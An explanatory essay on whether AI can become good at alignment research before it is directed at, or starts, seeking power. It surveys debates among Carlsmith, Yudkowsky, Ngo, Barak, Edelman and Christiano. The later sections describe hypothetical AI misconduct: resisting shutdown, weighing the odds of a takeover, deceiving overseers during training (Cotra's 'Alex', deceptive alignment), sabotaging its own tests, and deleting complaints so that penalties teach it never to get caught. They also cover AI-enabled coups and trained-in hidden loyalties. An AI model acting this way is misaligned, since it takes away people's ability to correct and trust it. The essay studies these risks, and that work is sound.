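# Can superhuman alignment research arrive before a superintelligence is directed at seeking power?

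## What would have to come before what?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check. This is much harder with a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it would understand its work better than the people judging it. Many researchers doubt that humans alone can finish alignment research before someone builds such a system, which is why many plans for safe superintelligence have AI do much of the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined these plans in a series of essays in 2025, gives the example of OpenAI's former superalignment team, which set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align stronger and stronger systems.

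A plan of this kind requires AI to become very good at alignment research before anyone directs comparably capable AI to gain power, and before such an AI starts gaining power without being asked. Otherwise, the research may arrive too late for anyone to use it.

How much research the plan needs depends on what counts as "alignment", and standards in the field vary widely. Two of them require much less than a complete theory of safe minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would settle for a powerful AI that carries out one decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques will fail to achieve even that. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, have kept control, and can safely get the main benefits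 out of them. He does not require a method that works forever or on every more powerful system, since the first safe superintelligence could help with the rest.

The event to avoid is takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future away from humans. Carlsmith prefers "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests one AI, or one conspiracy of AIs, carrying out a single plan. Many systems with unrelated aims could fight and trade among themselves and still end up together holding all the power. He leaves out cases where people hand over power voluntarily, but adds that these handovers make a later seizure easier. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage that security.

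### A theorem and a company

Among hard tasks, proving a theorem is one of the least like seeking power. The statement to be proved is fixed in advance. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check it, and no competitor or regulator can make a correct proof wrong. An AI can practise on millions of theorems and learn each time whether its proof is correct.

Running a company for ten years is a power-seeking task, meaning that success largely consists of gaining money, influence, territory or control over others. The owners want growth, and nearly every step towards it, such as raising capital, taking customers from a rival or lobbying for more favourable regulation, is itself such a gain. It is also a long-horizon task, meaning that success depends on many other actors and people can judge it only after months or years. A decision in the second year may look like a mistake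 until the sixth, and nobody can rerun the decade to see how the alternative would have gone.

Seeking power and planning over long horizons often go together, but either can occur without the other. Restoring a forest takes decades and need not make anyone powerful. An attempt to gain power by breaking into a rival's computers might take only a few days. An argument that AI will be slow to master ten-year strategies is therefore only a partial argument that it will be slow to master seeking power.

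Alignment research falls somewhere between the theorem and the company. Some of it has progress that can be measured with a number, some looks like ordinary experimental science, and some consists of arguments that experts can only think over and dispute. Much of the disagreement is about where exactly it falls.

### Two ways for the time to run out

The phrase "directed at seeking power" describes an AI obeying people who give it that task, such as a company that tells its AI to win a market or a government that tells its AI to win a war. The worry behind the phrase also includes an AI that seeks power although nobody asked it to. Carlsmith calls this "going rogue" and defines it as an AI engaging in behaviour such as resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or acquiring unauthorised resources, when neither its user nor its designer intended this.

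Directing an AI to seek power can end the time for alignment research even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Suppose one firm's AI starts to outcompete its rivals. The rivals then have a strong reason to deploy whatever they have, even if they haven't checked it, and the leading firm has a strong reason not to pause. Meanwhile, its AI accumulates accounts, contracts, servers and staff who take its instructions. If training left even a modest flaw in the AI's aims, a flawed system now has real resources and a task that rewards keeping them. If there is no flaw, whoever gave the orders may be powerful enough to ignore anyone who wants more research first.

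When an AI seeks power without being directed to, the time for alignment research ends in a different way, because the AI disrupts the research itself. Alignment researchers normally find a fault, correct it and test again, and an AI that hides its faults or resists correction breaks that cycle. The damage is worse if the same AI, or a closely related one, is doing the alignment research, because it could then slip errors into the results or hold back good work that it is able to do.

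People directing AI to seek power and AI seeking power unasked are separate events, and different things would prevent them. The first depends on profit, rivalry and law, while the second depends on what training actually instils, which laws don't determine. But the first makes the second easier, because an AI with years of practice at gaining power on instruction has the skills, and probably the access, to do so without instruction.

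### The capability frontier and the safety range

In Carlsmith's simple picture of safety, AI systems sit on a single scale from weak to powerful. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built so far. The developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful system it knows how to build and use safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays below the top of that range, and this has to remain true all the way to superintelligence.

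Three things help a developer keep its AI within the range of capabilities it can handle safely. Progress on safety extends that range, accurate risk evaluation lets the developer know where it ends, and restraint holds back frontier capabilities. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a rather weak flashlight for spotting it, and they need the self-control not to step forward until they have cleared the ground.

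Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top of the safety range is 12 units above the frontier, and that the frontier climbs 3 units a month while the range climbs 2. The gap closes by one unit a month, so the developer has a year before the frontier overtakes the range. If AI makes both capability and safety research four times faster, the frontier climbs 12 units a month and the range 8, and the developer has three months. The frontier overtakes the range at the same level of capability as before, but there is less time to notice and react. To avoid being overtaken, the developer has to speed up safety research by more than capability research, or deliberately slow the frontier.

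Carlsmith acknowledges that the real situation is messier. Capability has many dimensions, so a system can be weak at one thing and dangerous at another. Safety is a matter of probability, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe. The most serious complication is that there are many developers, each with its own frontier and range. A careful company can stay inside its range for years and still suffer when a careless one fails to stay inside its own, and the fear of falling behind pushes all of them to take more risk.

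### AI that helps, AI that replaces, AI that people can trust

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Carlsmith's definition also requires the AI to do the work safely.

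Automating safety research is appealing when time is short because human experts are few and slow. If AI takes over the work of making AI more capable while people still do the safety research by hand, capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to make them safe. Carlsmith also argues that, even without time pressure, building a safe automated researcher should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. If humans could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher first and have its help with the rest. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the researcher. He acknowledges that neither approach may work, which would leave people to either refrain from building superintelligence or look for another source of better minds, such as computer emulations of human brains.

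"AI doing alignment research" covers at least three milestones that could arrive years apart, though people often speak of it as one.

The lowest threshold is AI that helps by writing code for experiments, suggesting ideas and finding flaws in drafts, while people decide what to work on and what to believe. This is valuable, but the work left to people limits how much it can speed up research. If AI does four fifths of the work instantly and people do the remaining fifth at their old pace, research goes only five times faster.

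If AI replaces the researchers, people no longer limit the pace of research, because thousands of copies can work day and night without waiting for anyone. But more results do not by themselves raise the safety range, which depends on what the developer *knows* how to make safe. If a few hundred of ten thousand papers contained serious errors that nobody could pick out, a developer relying on those papers to train the next system would be guessing about whether it was safe.

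The milestone that must come first is AI whose results people can rely on when they decide whether to build something more powerful. They might trust the results because they can check the research itself, or because they know enough about how the AI was developed and how it behaves elsewhere. Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from "hand-off", the point where people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. Without hand-off, people might still supervise AI researchers much better than themselves and step in only when they see a problem.

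Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. If he is right, someone will probably have an AI with enough raw ability to do the research for at least some period before a takeover. That is encouraging, but it leaves open how long the period would last and whether anyone would get research from the AI that they can confidently use.

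### The debates behind the question

The question took its present form in September 2021, in a written conversation between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ngo thought AI would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He argued that evolution shaped human brains for surviving and competing in groups and hardly at all for science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be easier to build than an Einstein-level conqueror. Yudkowsky replied by analogy that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without it also gaining the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two skills share too much.

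Yudkowsky and Ngo were closer on theorems than this suggests. In comments on Ngo's written case later that month, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He did not say the same of an AI designing nanomachinery, which he considered a problem of a different order. He also denied that alignment research resembles proving theorems. He had told Ngo that to "solve alignment for us", an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing nanomachinery.

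Ngo's prediction is also about ability, which is only loosely tied to either of the events that could end the time available. An AI might be able to seek power for years before it does so. An AI that is merely good at seeking power might also manage to take over if people have already put it in charge of many important things.

Two texts from 2022 widened the argument. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano's response to *AGI Ruin*, argued that AI would greatly speed up alignment research as well as capabilities before it became catastrophically dangerous. Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before working as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, held that AI will be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.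 Christiano objected in the comments that AI could come to pursue long-term goals even if nobody wanted its help with long-term planning.

The dispute is unresolved. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes their concern seriously but finds it less worrying, especially for AIs of intermediate capability, which would do the safety research.

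Which comes first depends on several claims that can be true or false separately:

- People will gain enough from giving capable AI power-seeking tasks that they do it as soon as they can.
- Training AI for ordinary work can produce systems that seek power unasked.
- Extra intelligence helps less with leadership and strategy than with science, and AI will master the two in that order.
- People can tell good alignment research from bad when a smarter AI has produced it.
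- AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up capabilities.
- Developers or governments can hold back the frontier, or the dangerous uses, for long enough to matter.

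## Why would anyone direct a capable AI at tasks that require gaining power?

Companies, armies and political campaigns already compete for things one side can gain only if another loses them, such as market share, territory and votes. An AI that could win more of these than a human staff would be very valuable to whoever controlled it, and this is the main reason to expect someone to assign it that task.

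Suppose two supermarket chains serve the same towns. One lets an AI set prices, negotiate with suppliers and choose sites for new shops, and starts taking customers from the other, whose managers still make these decisions. The owners of the losing chain can copy their rival or watch their business shrink. Generals face the same choice with more at stake, because a country that loses a war may not get another chance. A few early adopters in each field are enough to create this pressure, even if most people aren't reckless, because everyone else then has to respond to them.

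How urgently they have to respond depends on the size of the advantage. Take two firms of equal size, again with invented numbers. If one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 15, the slower firm still has about 44 per cent of their combined sales after five years, and its owners can wait for safer AI. If the faster firm grows by 50 per cent a year, the slower firm's share falls to less than a fifth. So the pressure to hand an AI the whole task of gaining ground is urgent only if doing so works much better than using the same AI more cautiously.

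### Why buyers might want an AI that plans

Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that there will probably be strong incentives to build AI that could do tasks that require gaining power. Such AI would outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. It would also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. That model would represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, which Carlsmith calls "strategic awareness".

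A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, isn't strategically aware because it plans its moves using only a model of the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't strategically aware either, unless it writes the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

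Carlsmith expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Selling a new product, running a series of experiments and winning an election all require working out which actions will lead to the desired result, in a situation that is partly new and leaves little room for trial and error. An AI that can't do this can do only part of the work. For business or military strategy, the AI also has to understand which means of exercising power exist and what effects using them would have.

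Carlsmith adds that building a planner may be the most efficient option even for tasks that don't need one. Many tasks come with little training data, so it may be easiest to train one general planner with broad knowledge and then adapt it to each task. Planning might also appear in a sophisticated system whose developers never aimed for it. Carlsmith counts both as incentives to build planners. Similarly, if flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

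Carlsmith takes seriously several reasons why planners might not be uniquely useful. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require one. Specialised systems may do better than general ones in many workplaces, as specialised workers do. The dangers of planners may also deter some buyers. He also thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with little understanding of the wider world. If planners turned out not to be uniquely useful, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

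One of his reasons for doubt is weaker now. In 2021 he pointed out that existing AI systems either didn't plan or had no strategic awareness, and suggested that this might indicate which kinds of AI would be in demand. By late 2026 OpenAI and Meta were competing to sell agents that act on their users' behalf.

An AI can do some planning without being a relentless strategist. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates this with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows, while a far more strategic one might upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Most customers would pay for the window control but wouldn't want the mining empire. Firms buying business software may have similar preferences, in which case much of the demand is for AI that plans a little.

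A company could also get long-term strategy by combining AI systems that each do part of the work. In Carlsmith's example, one system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. The designers built the combined system to try to raise the company's earnings, even though no single component tries to do so.

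People could do some of these jobs themselves, such as judging whether a plan is legal, and Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful check. He also expects growing pressure to remove people from these jobs, because they slow the system down. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote in 2018 that nobody really wants advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds; they want "a money pump spitting cash at us". Branwen granted that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay such agents, but expected the pressure to always be there.

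### How gaining market share differs from taking over

A supermarket chain that doubles its market share has gained power, but it is nowhere near a takeover. It still pays taxes and obeys court orders. Its staff can resign, its bank can refuse it a loan, and its customers can go elsewhere.

This kind of growth would threaten human control only if AI ran so much of the economy or the armed forces that people could not switch it off without ruining themselves. One firm's AI is unlikely to reach that scale, but similar systems in thousands of firms might reach it together. The people in charge would also have to leave the real decisions to AI, perhaps because checking its decisions takes too long. And regulators and courts would have to be too weak or slow to intervene. Competition authorities can break up a company and courts can freeze its assets, but these cases often take years, and each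 authority's powers largely end at its own border.

People can bring a takeover closer without wanting one. A board that drops a layer of human approval to save money, or a legislature that exempts a promising industry from a rule, does so a little, for ordinary reasons. That makes the commercial incentive dangerous in the long run, but it also gives people many chances to stop.

In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against expecting AI doom, one participant pointed out that people will want AI to run multinational corporations. This requires many of the skills an AI would need to take control of humans, including engineering, research into powerful technologies, managing large organisations and communicating with people and other AIs. The reply was that an AI would have to be close to the best at all of these to conquer the world, which is very unlikely because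 no human comes close.

The comparison with humans seems weak. A person has time to master only one or two professions, but a developer can train a single model on the written record of all of them, and copies with different strengths could work together. The comparison is more convincing for early systems, which may be excellent at engineering but poor at negotiation.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* raises a related doubt, that battles and elections are too complex for anyone to control perfectly, however clever. But people would still have a reason to use AI for these tasks. A general, for example, will pay for an AI that improves the odds in a battle, even if it can't guarantee victory.

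### A human chief executive with AI engineers

Barak and Edelman argue against the incentive that matters most for takeover, the incentive to let AI set the strategy. They accept that AI will far surpass humans in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that plans over years. But they deny that such an AI would have much of an advantage over people who do the long-term planning themselves and use AI for everything else.

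Barak and Edelman's case depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. People can evaluate software, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its own merits soon after an AI produces it. A strategy for a company or a country is a long-term task and can't be evaluated so early. By this definition, choosing stocks to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, while raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. Barak and Edelman also count systems that drive cars and execute trades as short-term AIs, so a short-term AI need not be passive.

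In the paper's sense, an agent has a goal if pursuit of that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did. A goal is long-term if it requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of agents involved. To illustrate that scale, the paper mentions setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without being detected.

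Loss of control, they argue, requires two hypotheses to be true:

- "There will exist a powerful AI that has long-term goals."
- "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful."

The existence of long-term AI is not enough for a takeover, because such an AI would have to beat humans who could use short-term AI to write secure software, design weapons and watch for intruders. Barak and Edelman therefore need the stronger hypothesis to be false. That hypothesis also affects incentives, because if it is true, a company or country that restricts itself to short-term AI suffers a severe competitive disadvantage. Otherwise, the company can keep its human strategists and lose little.

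One thought experiment imagines a competition between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. In the human-led firm, an AI adviser may simulate decisions and recommend one, but it has to explain how the decision would improve something people can understand, such as revenue. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive decides and then looks at the results.

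The rival firm's AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that no human adviser or executive could. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible moves and replies can justify. It would have no short explanation, might show no measurable gains along the way, and would work only if the owners followed it to the end, so they would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this, given how much people argue about the performance of human chief executives. They also doubt that such strategies would work, because the real world is too unpredictable for plans that depend on long chains of moves.

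An AI might instead have superhuman instincts about business that it can't put into words. Barak and Edelman don't rule this out, but they saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022. They add that a great chief executive's gut feeling is often less about particular decisions than about which measure to prioritise, such as market share over short-term profit.

If this argument is right, most of the value of AI comes from work that people can assess piece by piece, and they have only a weak incentive to hand strategy over to AI. There are several reasons to think the argument is overstated.

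- A footnote in their own essay points the other way. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, and Barak and Edelman presume that this is because the human had become superfluous. Chess is much more predictable than business, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows that a partnership which works for years can stop being worthwhile.
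- Short-term and long-term work are hard to separate by profession. A reader objected that scientists pursue programmes lasting decades, such as the one that led from Richard Hamilton's ideas to Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many executives think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. If so, AI good enough to replace senior scientists may already have much of what a strategist needs.
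- Human judgement takes time. If AI engineers did a year's development in a week, a human chief executive would have to make a year's worth of strategic decisions every week. The all-AI firm might win on speed even if its strategies were no wiser.

Barak and Edelman also suggest that developers could extract useful short-term components from a long-term AI and get most of its benefits with less risk. Christiano replied in the comments that this seemed extremely difficult and that he knew of no compelling example. Edelman agreed that it would probably be very hard. Christiano did accept that AI will tend to have its greatest advantage over people in short, well-defined decisions. If he is also right that long-term goals could arise without developers wanting them, the weak commercial incentive to create such goals is much less reassuring.

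Even if Barak and Edelman are entirely right about strategy, AI can still be central to a struggle for power. An AI that writes a thousand campaign messages and learns by the next morning which ones bring in donations has only short-term goals by their definition, as does one that finds flaws in an enemy's computers. Yet both can make a human's long-term plan for gaining power succeed. Rivals who see this happening still have reason to hurry, so keeping humans in charge of a firm's strategy may remove one route to a takeover while leaving much of the race in place.

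### Who pays when an AI misbehaves?

People have less incentive to use AI for a task if they will be harmed when it goes wrong. In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Edelman argued that users usually will be. He compared deploying a misaligned AI to hiring a badly misaligned employee, using shoddy accounting or secretly cutting corners on an engineering project. All of these put the employer at serious risk, and companies take expensive steps to avoid them.

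A critic had compared misalignment to climate change, where decades of measurements and visible damage have not stopped major polluters, and companies often respond with gestures that cost them little. Edelman thought the comparison failed because almost all the harm from emissions falls on people other than the emitter. He said he would find the argument convincing if the same were true of misalignment, but he was very uncertain whether it would be.

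The critic then described how this could happen. Some companies discover that their AI systems are falsifying accounts. They penalise the behaviour in training and it stops, but only because the systems have learned to appear honest. A few people object that this doesn't make the AI aligned, but they get only a polite acknowledgement. Governments make the same training compulsory, the number of known failures falls, and AI takes over more and more of the economy until it can do catastrophic damage. At each point the company has fixed the problem that was costing it money. The critic likened this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription helps a patient but adds to resistance that harms everyone.

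This scenario depends on the superficial repair being easier than the real one. Christiano thought that tampering by AI would almost certainly hurt a company's profits somewhat, which supports Edelman. But he expected that in many fields a company could quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits. He thought companies would probably fix the underlying fault if there was a fairly easy technical solution. Otherwise, he expected the companies willing to accept superficial repairs to gain ground, and the others to tell themselves that someone else would do it anyway.

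The employee and pollution comparisons seem to fit different parts of the same problem. If an AI agent buys the wrong flight, somebody loses money immediately, and the company selling the agent has to deal with angry customers. A hidden fault that matters only after AI controls half an industry costs the seller nothing for years. The eventual damage may far exceed what the company is worth, and its owners can lose no more than they invested. Ordinary commercial caution therefore works best on the failures least likely to lead to a takeover.

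### People who want power for themselves

Some people want power over a country for its own sake, even without pressure from competitors. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help them. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If AI can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need their cooperation to seize power.

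People could use capable AI to gain power in several ways. A head of government might build up military and administrative AI that obeys one leader personally, regardless of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a loyalty into a system that the army later buys. Or a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI might use it to plan, develop weapons and break into military computers faster than anyone else could react.

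The commercial argument depends on a large advantage and many adopters, but a coup needs only one determined group with the right access. The plotters can also supply any long-term strategy themselves. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that people will use AI for warfare and manipulation, but deliberately leave these risks out of their essay.

An obedient AI would help people plotting a coup as well as it would help anyone else. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist with coups, check it for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving only a few people access to the strongest capabilities. Plotters also face ordinary deterrents, since those who fail tend to go to prison and an AI company's staff and records could expose them. Both deterrents weaken as fewer people need to know about the plot.

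### What people let AI do in late 2026

People already use AI systems to compete for money and military advantage. In the well-documented cases, people still choose the aims, but the number of steps a person has to approve varies from case to case.

Automated trading gives people the least opportunity to approve individual decisions. Trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to check each one, so firms set limits in advance on how much a program may buy or lose. The programs profit by beating other traders, but one that earns money every minute doesn't need a plan for the next decade, which is why Barak and Edelman can count it as short-term AI.

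Running a business gives an AI broader discretion. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put the model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set prices without needing permission for each one, while people did the physical work. The sums were small, though, and the staff could end the experiment at any time.

Military planning has far higher stakes, and people are more closely involved in the decisions. In March 2025 the US Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project in which AI agents help military staff draft and compare plans under human oversight. Officers make the decision, but they have less control if they don't have time to examine what the AI left out.

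Personal agents let the general public delegate tasks to AI. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than ten million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

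Since November, Dots have also been able to pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet never shows the agent the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment, for example with a fingerprint. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use the wallet.

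Booking a flight or buying shoes is far from seeking power, but Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time and agents to eventually have more control. OpenAI has also published tools and guidance to help businesses avoid accidentally blocking agents from their websites. But several retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms, which limits what an agent can do no matter how much its user trusts it.

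TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that OpenAI unveiled its Dots agents less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Each agent ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra and had its own cloud computer. OpenAI could hold back its most capable model and still compete with Meta because the model it had already released was good enough to sell as an agent.

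## Could AI systems seek power without being told to?

The people who buy AI agents still choose what the agents are for. But an AI could seek power without being asked to if training left it with a goal, even a harmless-sounding one, that power would help it reach.

### Why power is useful for most goals

An AI that aims to eradicate malaria and one that aims to cover the Moon with solar panels would both get further with more money, more computers and more people following their instructions. Both would fail if somebody turned them off or retrained them to pursue a different goal. So each has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even though power is not the final goal of either. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

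The argument is much weaker for short-term goals. An AI that cares only about winning a ten-minute chess game has no use for a bank account, because the game will be over before the money can help. Gaining power usually takes time and brings benefits only later, so the worry is mainly about AI with long-term goals.

Even an AI with a long-term goal may do better by cooperating. Carlsmith told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI will often get more of what it wants by controlling everything than by serving people. But he thinks the choice becomes much more complicated if many actors share power and developers have at least partly shaped the AI's values. The AI then has to consider what it would gain by taking control, how likely it is to succeed and how well it would do otherwise.

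Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continued cooperation is worth *c*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* on average, so the AI gains by trying only if *p* is greater than *c*. An AI that already gets 90 per cent of what it wants by cooperating needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success, while one that gets 5 per cent needs only slightly better than a 5 per cent chance. Good security lowers *p*, and giving the AI goals close to people's raises *c*. An AI that firmly refuses to deceive people might never do this calculation.

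An AI's attempt to seize power could become more likely to succeed as people come to depend on AI. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, by Cotra, describes a hypothetical company that uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task, then deploys many copies to do scientific research. While people can supervise Alex closely, its best strategy is to appear safe and deceive them only occasionally. Once the copies are changing the world faster than people can follow, seizing control becomes the best way to achieve most goals, including getting high rewards. Cotra assumes that the company races ahead and takes only the most basic precautions against takeover, but she doesn't claim that companies will behave like this.

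### Why short tasks might not teach long-term goals

Alex already makes long-term plans by the time it starts seeking power, because its developers wanted it to. Barak and Edelman instead expect powerful AI to learn mainly from short tasks, and they doubt that such training would produce long-term goals by accident.

One of their reasons concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *q*)^*H*. If *q* is 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 do so for 1,000. When nearly every attempt fails, the AI gets almost no information about which actions were good. AlphaZero could learn chess this way because the rules allow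 few moves and the program could return to a position and try something else, whereas a company cannot return to an earlier point and try a different decision.

They conclude that even AI meant for long projects will learn from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). They also doubt that it will learn much more on the job. They estimate that a worker reads about two million tokens a year, while a future AI will train on about a trillion, or roughly half a million years of reading (the essay gives five million, which seems to be a slip). Many of the AI's basic abilities would therefore be fixed before it starts work.

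Their other reason is that training strengthens whatever improves the score, so a long-term goal would emerge reliably only if pursuing it correlated with doing well on the short-term objective.

In Barak and Edelman's example, an AI programmer is given tests during training and rewarded if the software it writes passes them. After training, the company lets it write the tests for its own future work. The AI might now sabotage one task by writing a faulty test, which would earn it a low score on that task but make its later tests easy. With invented numbers, suppose honest work earns 1 point today and 0.6 on each of the next ten tasks, a total of 7. Sabotage earns nothing today and 1 point on each of the next ten, a total of 10. An AI that maximized its total score would choose sabotage. But training rewarded each task separately, so the AI learned to compare only today's scores, 1 point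 against 0, and should do the honest work.

The essay compares this with GPT-3, an early language model. A text that repeats "blah" becomes very predictable after about ten repetitions. A model trying to maximize its total prediction score over a long text might therefore repeat "blah" forever, even though the first few repetitions would score poorly. GPT-3 didn't do this, because it had learned to predict the next token of human-written text.

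The example is convincing about the particular scheme it describes, which training never rewarded, but less so as a general argument, because it assumes that each task's score accurately measures how well the task was done. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes might, for subtle reasons, produce an AI with long-term goals. They expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to care about the long term.

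Christiano too expected AI to be relatively weak at long-term planning, but he replied that it could have a long-term goal without being brilliant at pursuing it. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they still learn a good deal about how events unfold over years. He expected that a little more training could lead a capable model to use this knowledge to pursue distant goals, or that the model might start doing so without it.

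### How penalties could teach an AI never to get caught

Christiano's first explanation of how this might happen also involves an AI programmer. The AI's employer can train it in two ways. With process-based feedback, a reviewer reads the code, asks the AI to explain its decisions and judges the answers. With outcome-based feedback, the employer runs the code, measures how much computing power it uses and sees what customers report in the first hour. Running the code is extremely helpful, especially once the AI is a better engineer than the reviewer, so competition may push companies towards outcome-based feedback.

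But the employer can reward only the outcomes it can see. It sees no complaints whether the software has no faults or deletes the complaints. Training on the results therefore favours an AI that writes good code, but also one that falsifies logs or manipulates customers. At this stage the AI's goal is still short-term, because it only needs a good score within the hour.

Suppose the employer phones some customers a month later and discovers the missing complaints. It labels the incident as bad behaviour and trains the AI on it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that somebody will discover within a month. Both fit the new training data equally well. If the employer later finds a subtler case that stayed hidden for a year and trains the AI on that too, an AI that still cheats will do so in ways that stay hidden even longer.

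Taken to its conclusion, this teaches the AI never to get caught tampering. That is a long-term goal, because the tampering could be discovered at any time. Power would help the AI achieve it, since the safest way to avoid punishment is to make sure nobody can ever find the tampering or do anything about it.

Christiano compared this to overfitting, where a system learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of the rule behind them. He added that it could happen even if nobody trains on the discovered cases. Suppose 95 of 100 AI systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever they can, while five have long-term goals and behave well for now. A company that gets rid of every system it catches cheating will be left with the five that have long-term goals.

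In 2022 Christiano's "wild guess" was that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He meant a problem that would seriously reduce the usefulness of AI, a much less severe outcome than takeover. He also saw a benefit, because the problem would give researchers a concrete fault to study and repair.

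Barak replied that a company would divide the work among several AI systems. One might propose a feature and name the measure it should improve, another would write the code, and a third would earn rewards for finding bugs in it. Christiano agreed that companies will probably do this. He compared them to people who know nothing about software supervising Amazon's senior engineers, each of whom cares only about looking good today. The engineers can criticise and test one another's work, but the supervisors still have to decide whom to believe. He was fairly optimistic that such arrangements could work with AI somewhat beyond human level, though he didn't know how far beyond.

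### Good behaviour as a disguise

In deceptive alignment, Christiano's second explanation, an AI behaves well in training in order to keep a different goal for later.

Suppose an AI happens to have some long-term goal partway through training. If it scores badly, training will alter the AI and the goal may disappear. If it scores well, the goal may survive until people deploy the AI and give it more freedom. An AI that understands this has a reason to do what its trainers reward, whatever its goal is. A vast range of long-term goals can therefore lead to high scores, but only a narrow range of short-term goals can, because an AI with only short-term goals has to care about the score itself. Checking behaviour doesn't help much to tell the two kinds of AI apart, since both behave well whenever they think they are in training.

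This explanation meets Barak and Edelman's requirement that a long-term goal go together with success on the short-term objective, because the AI has worked out that success protects its goal.

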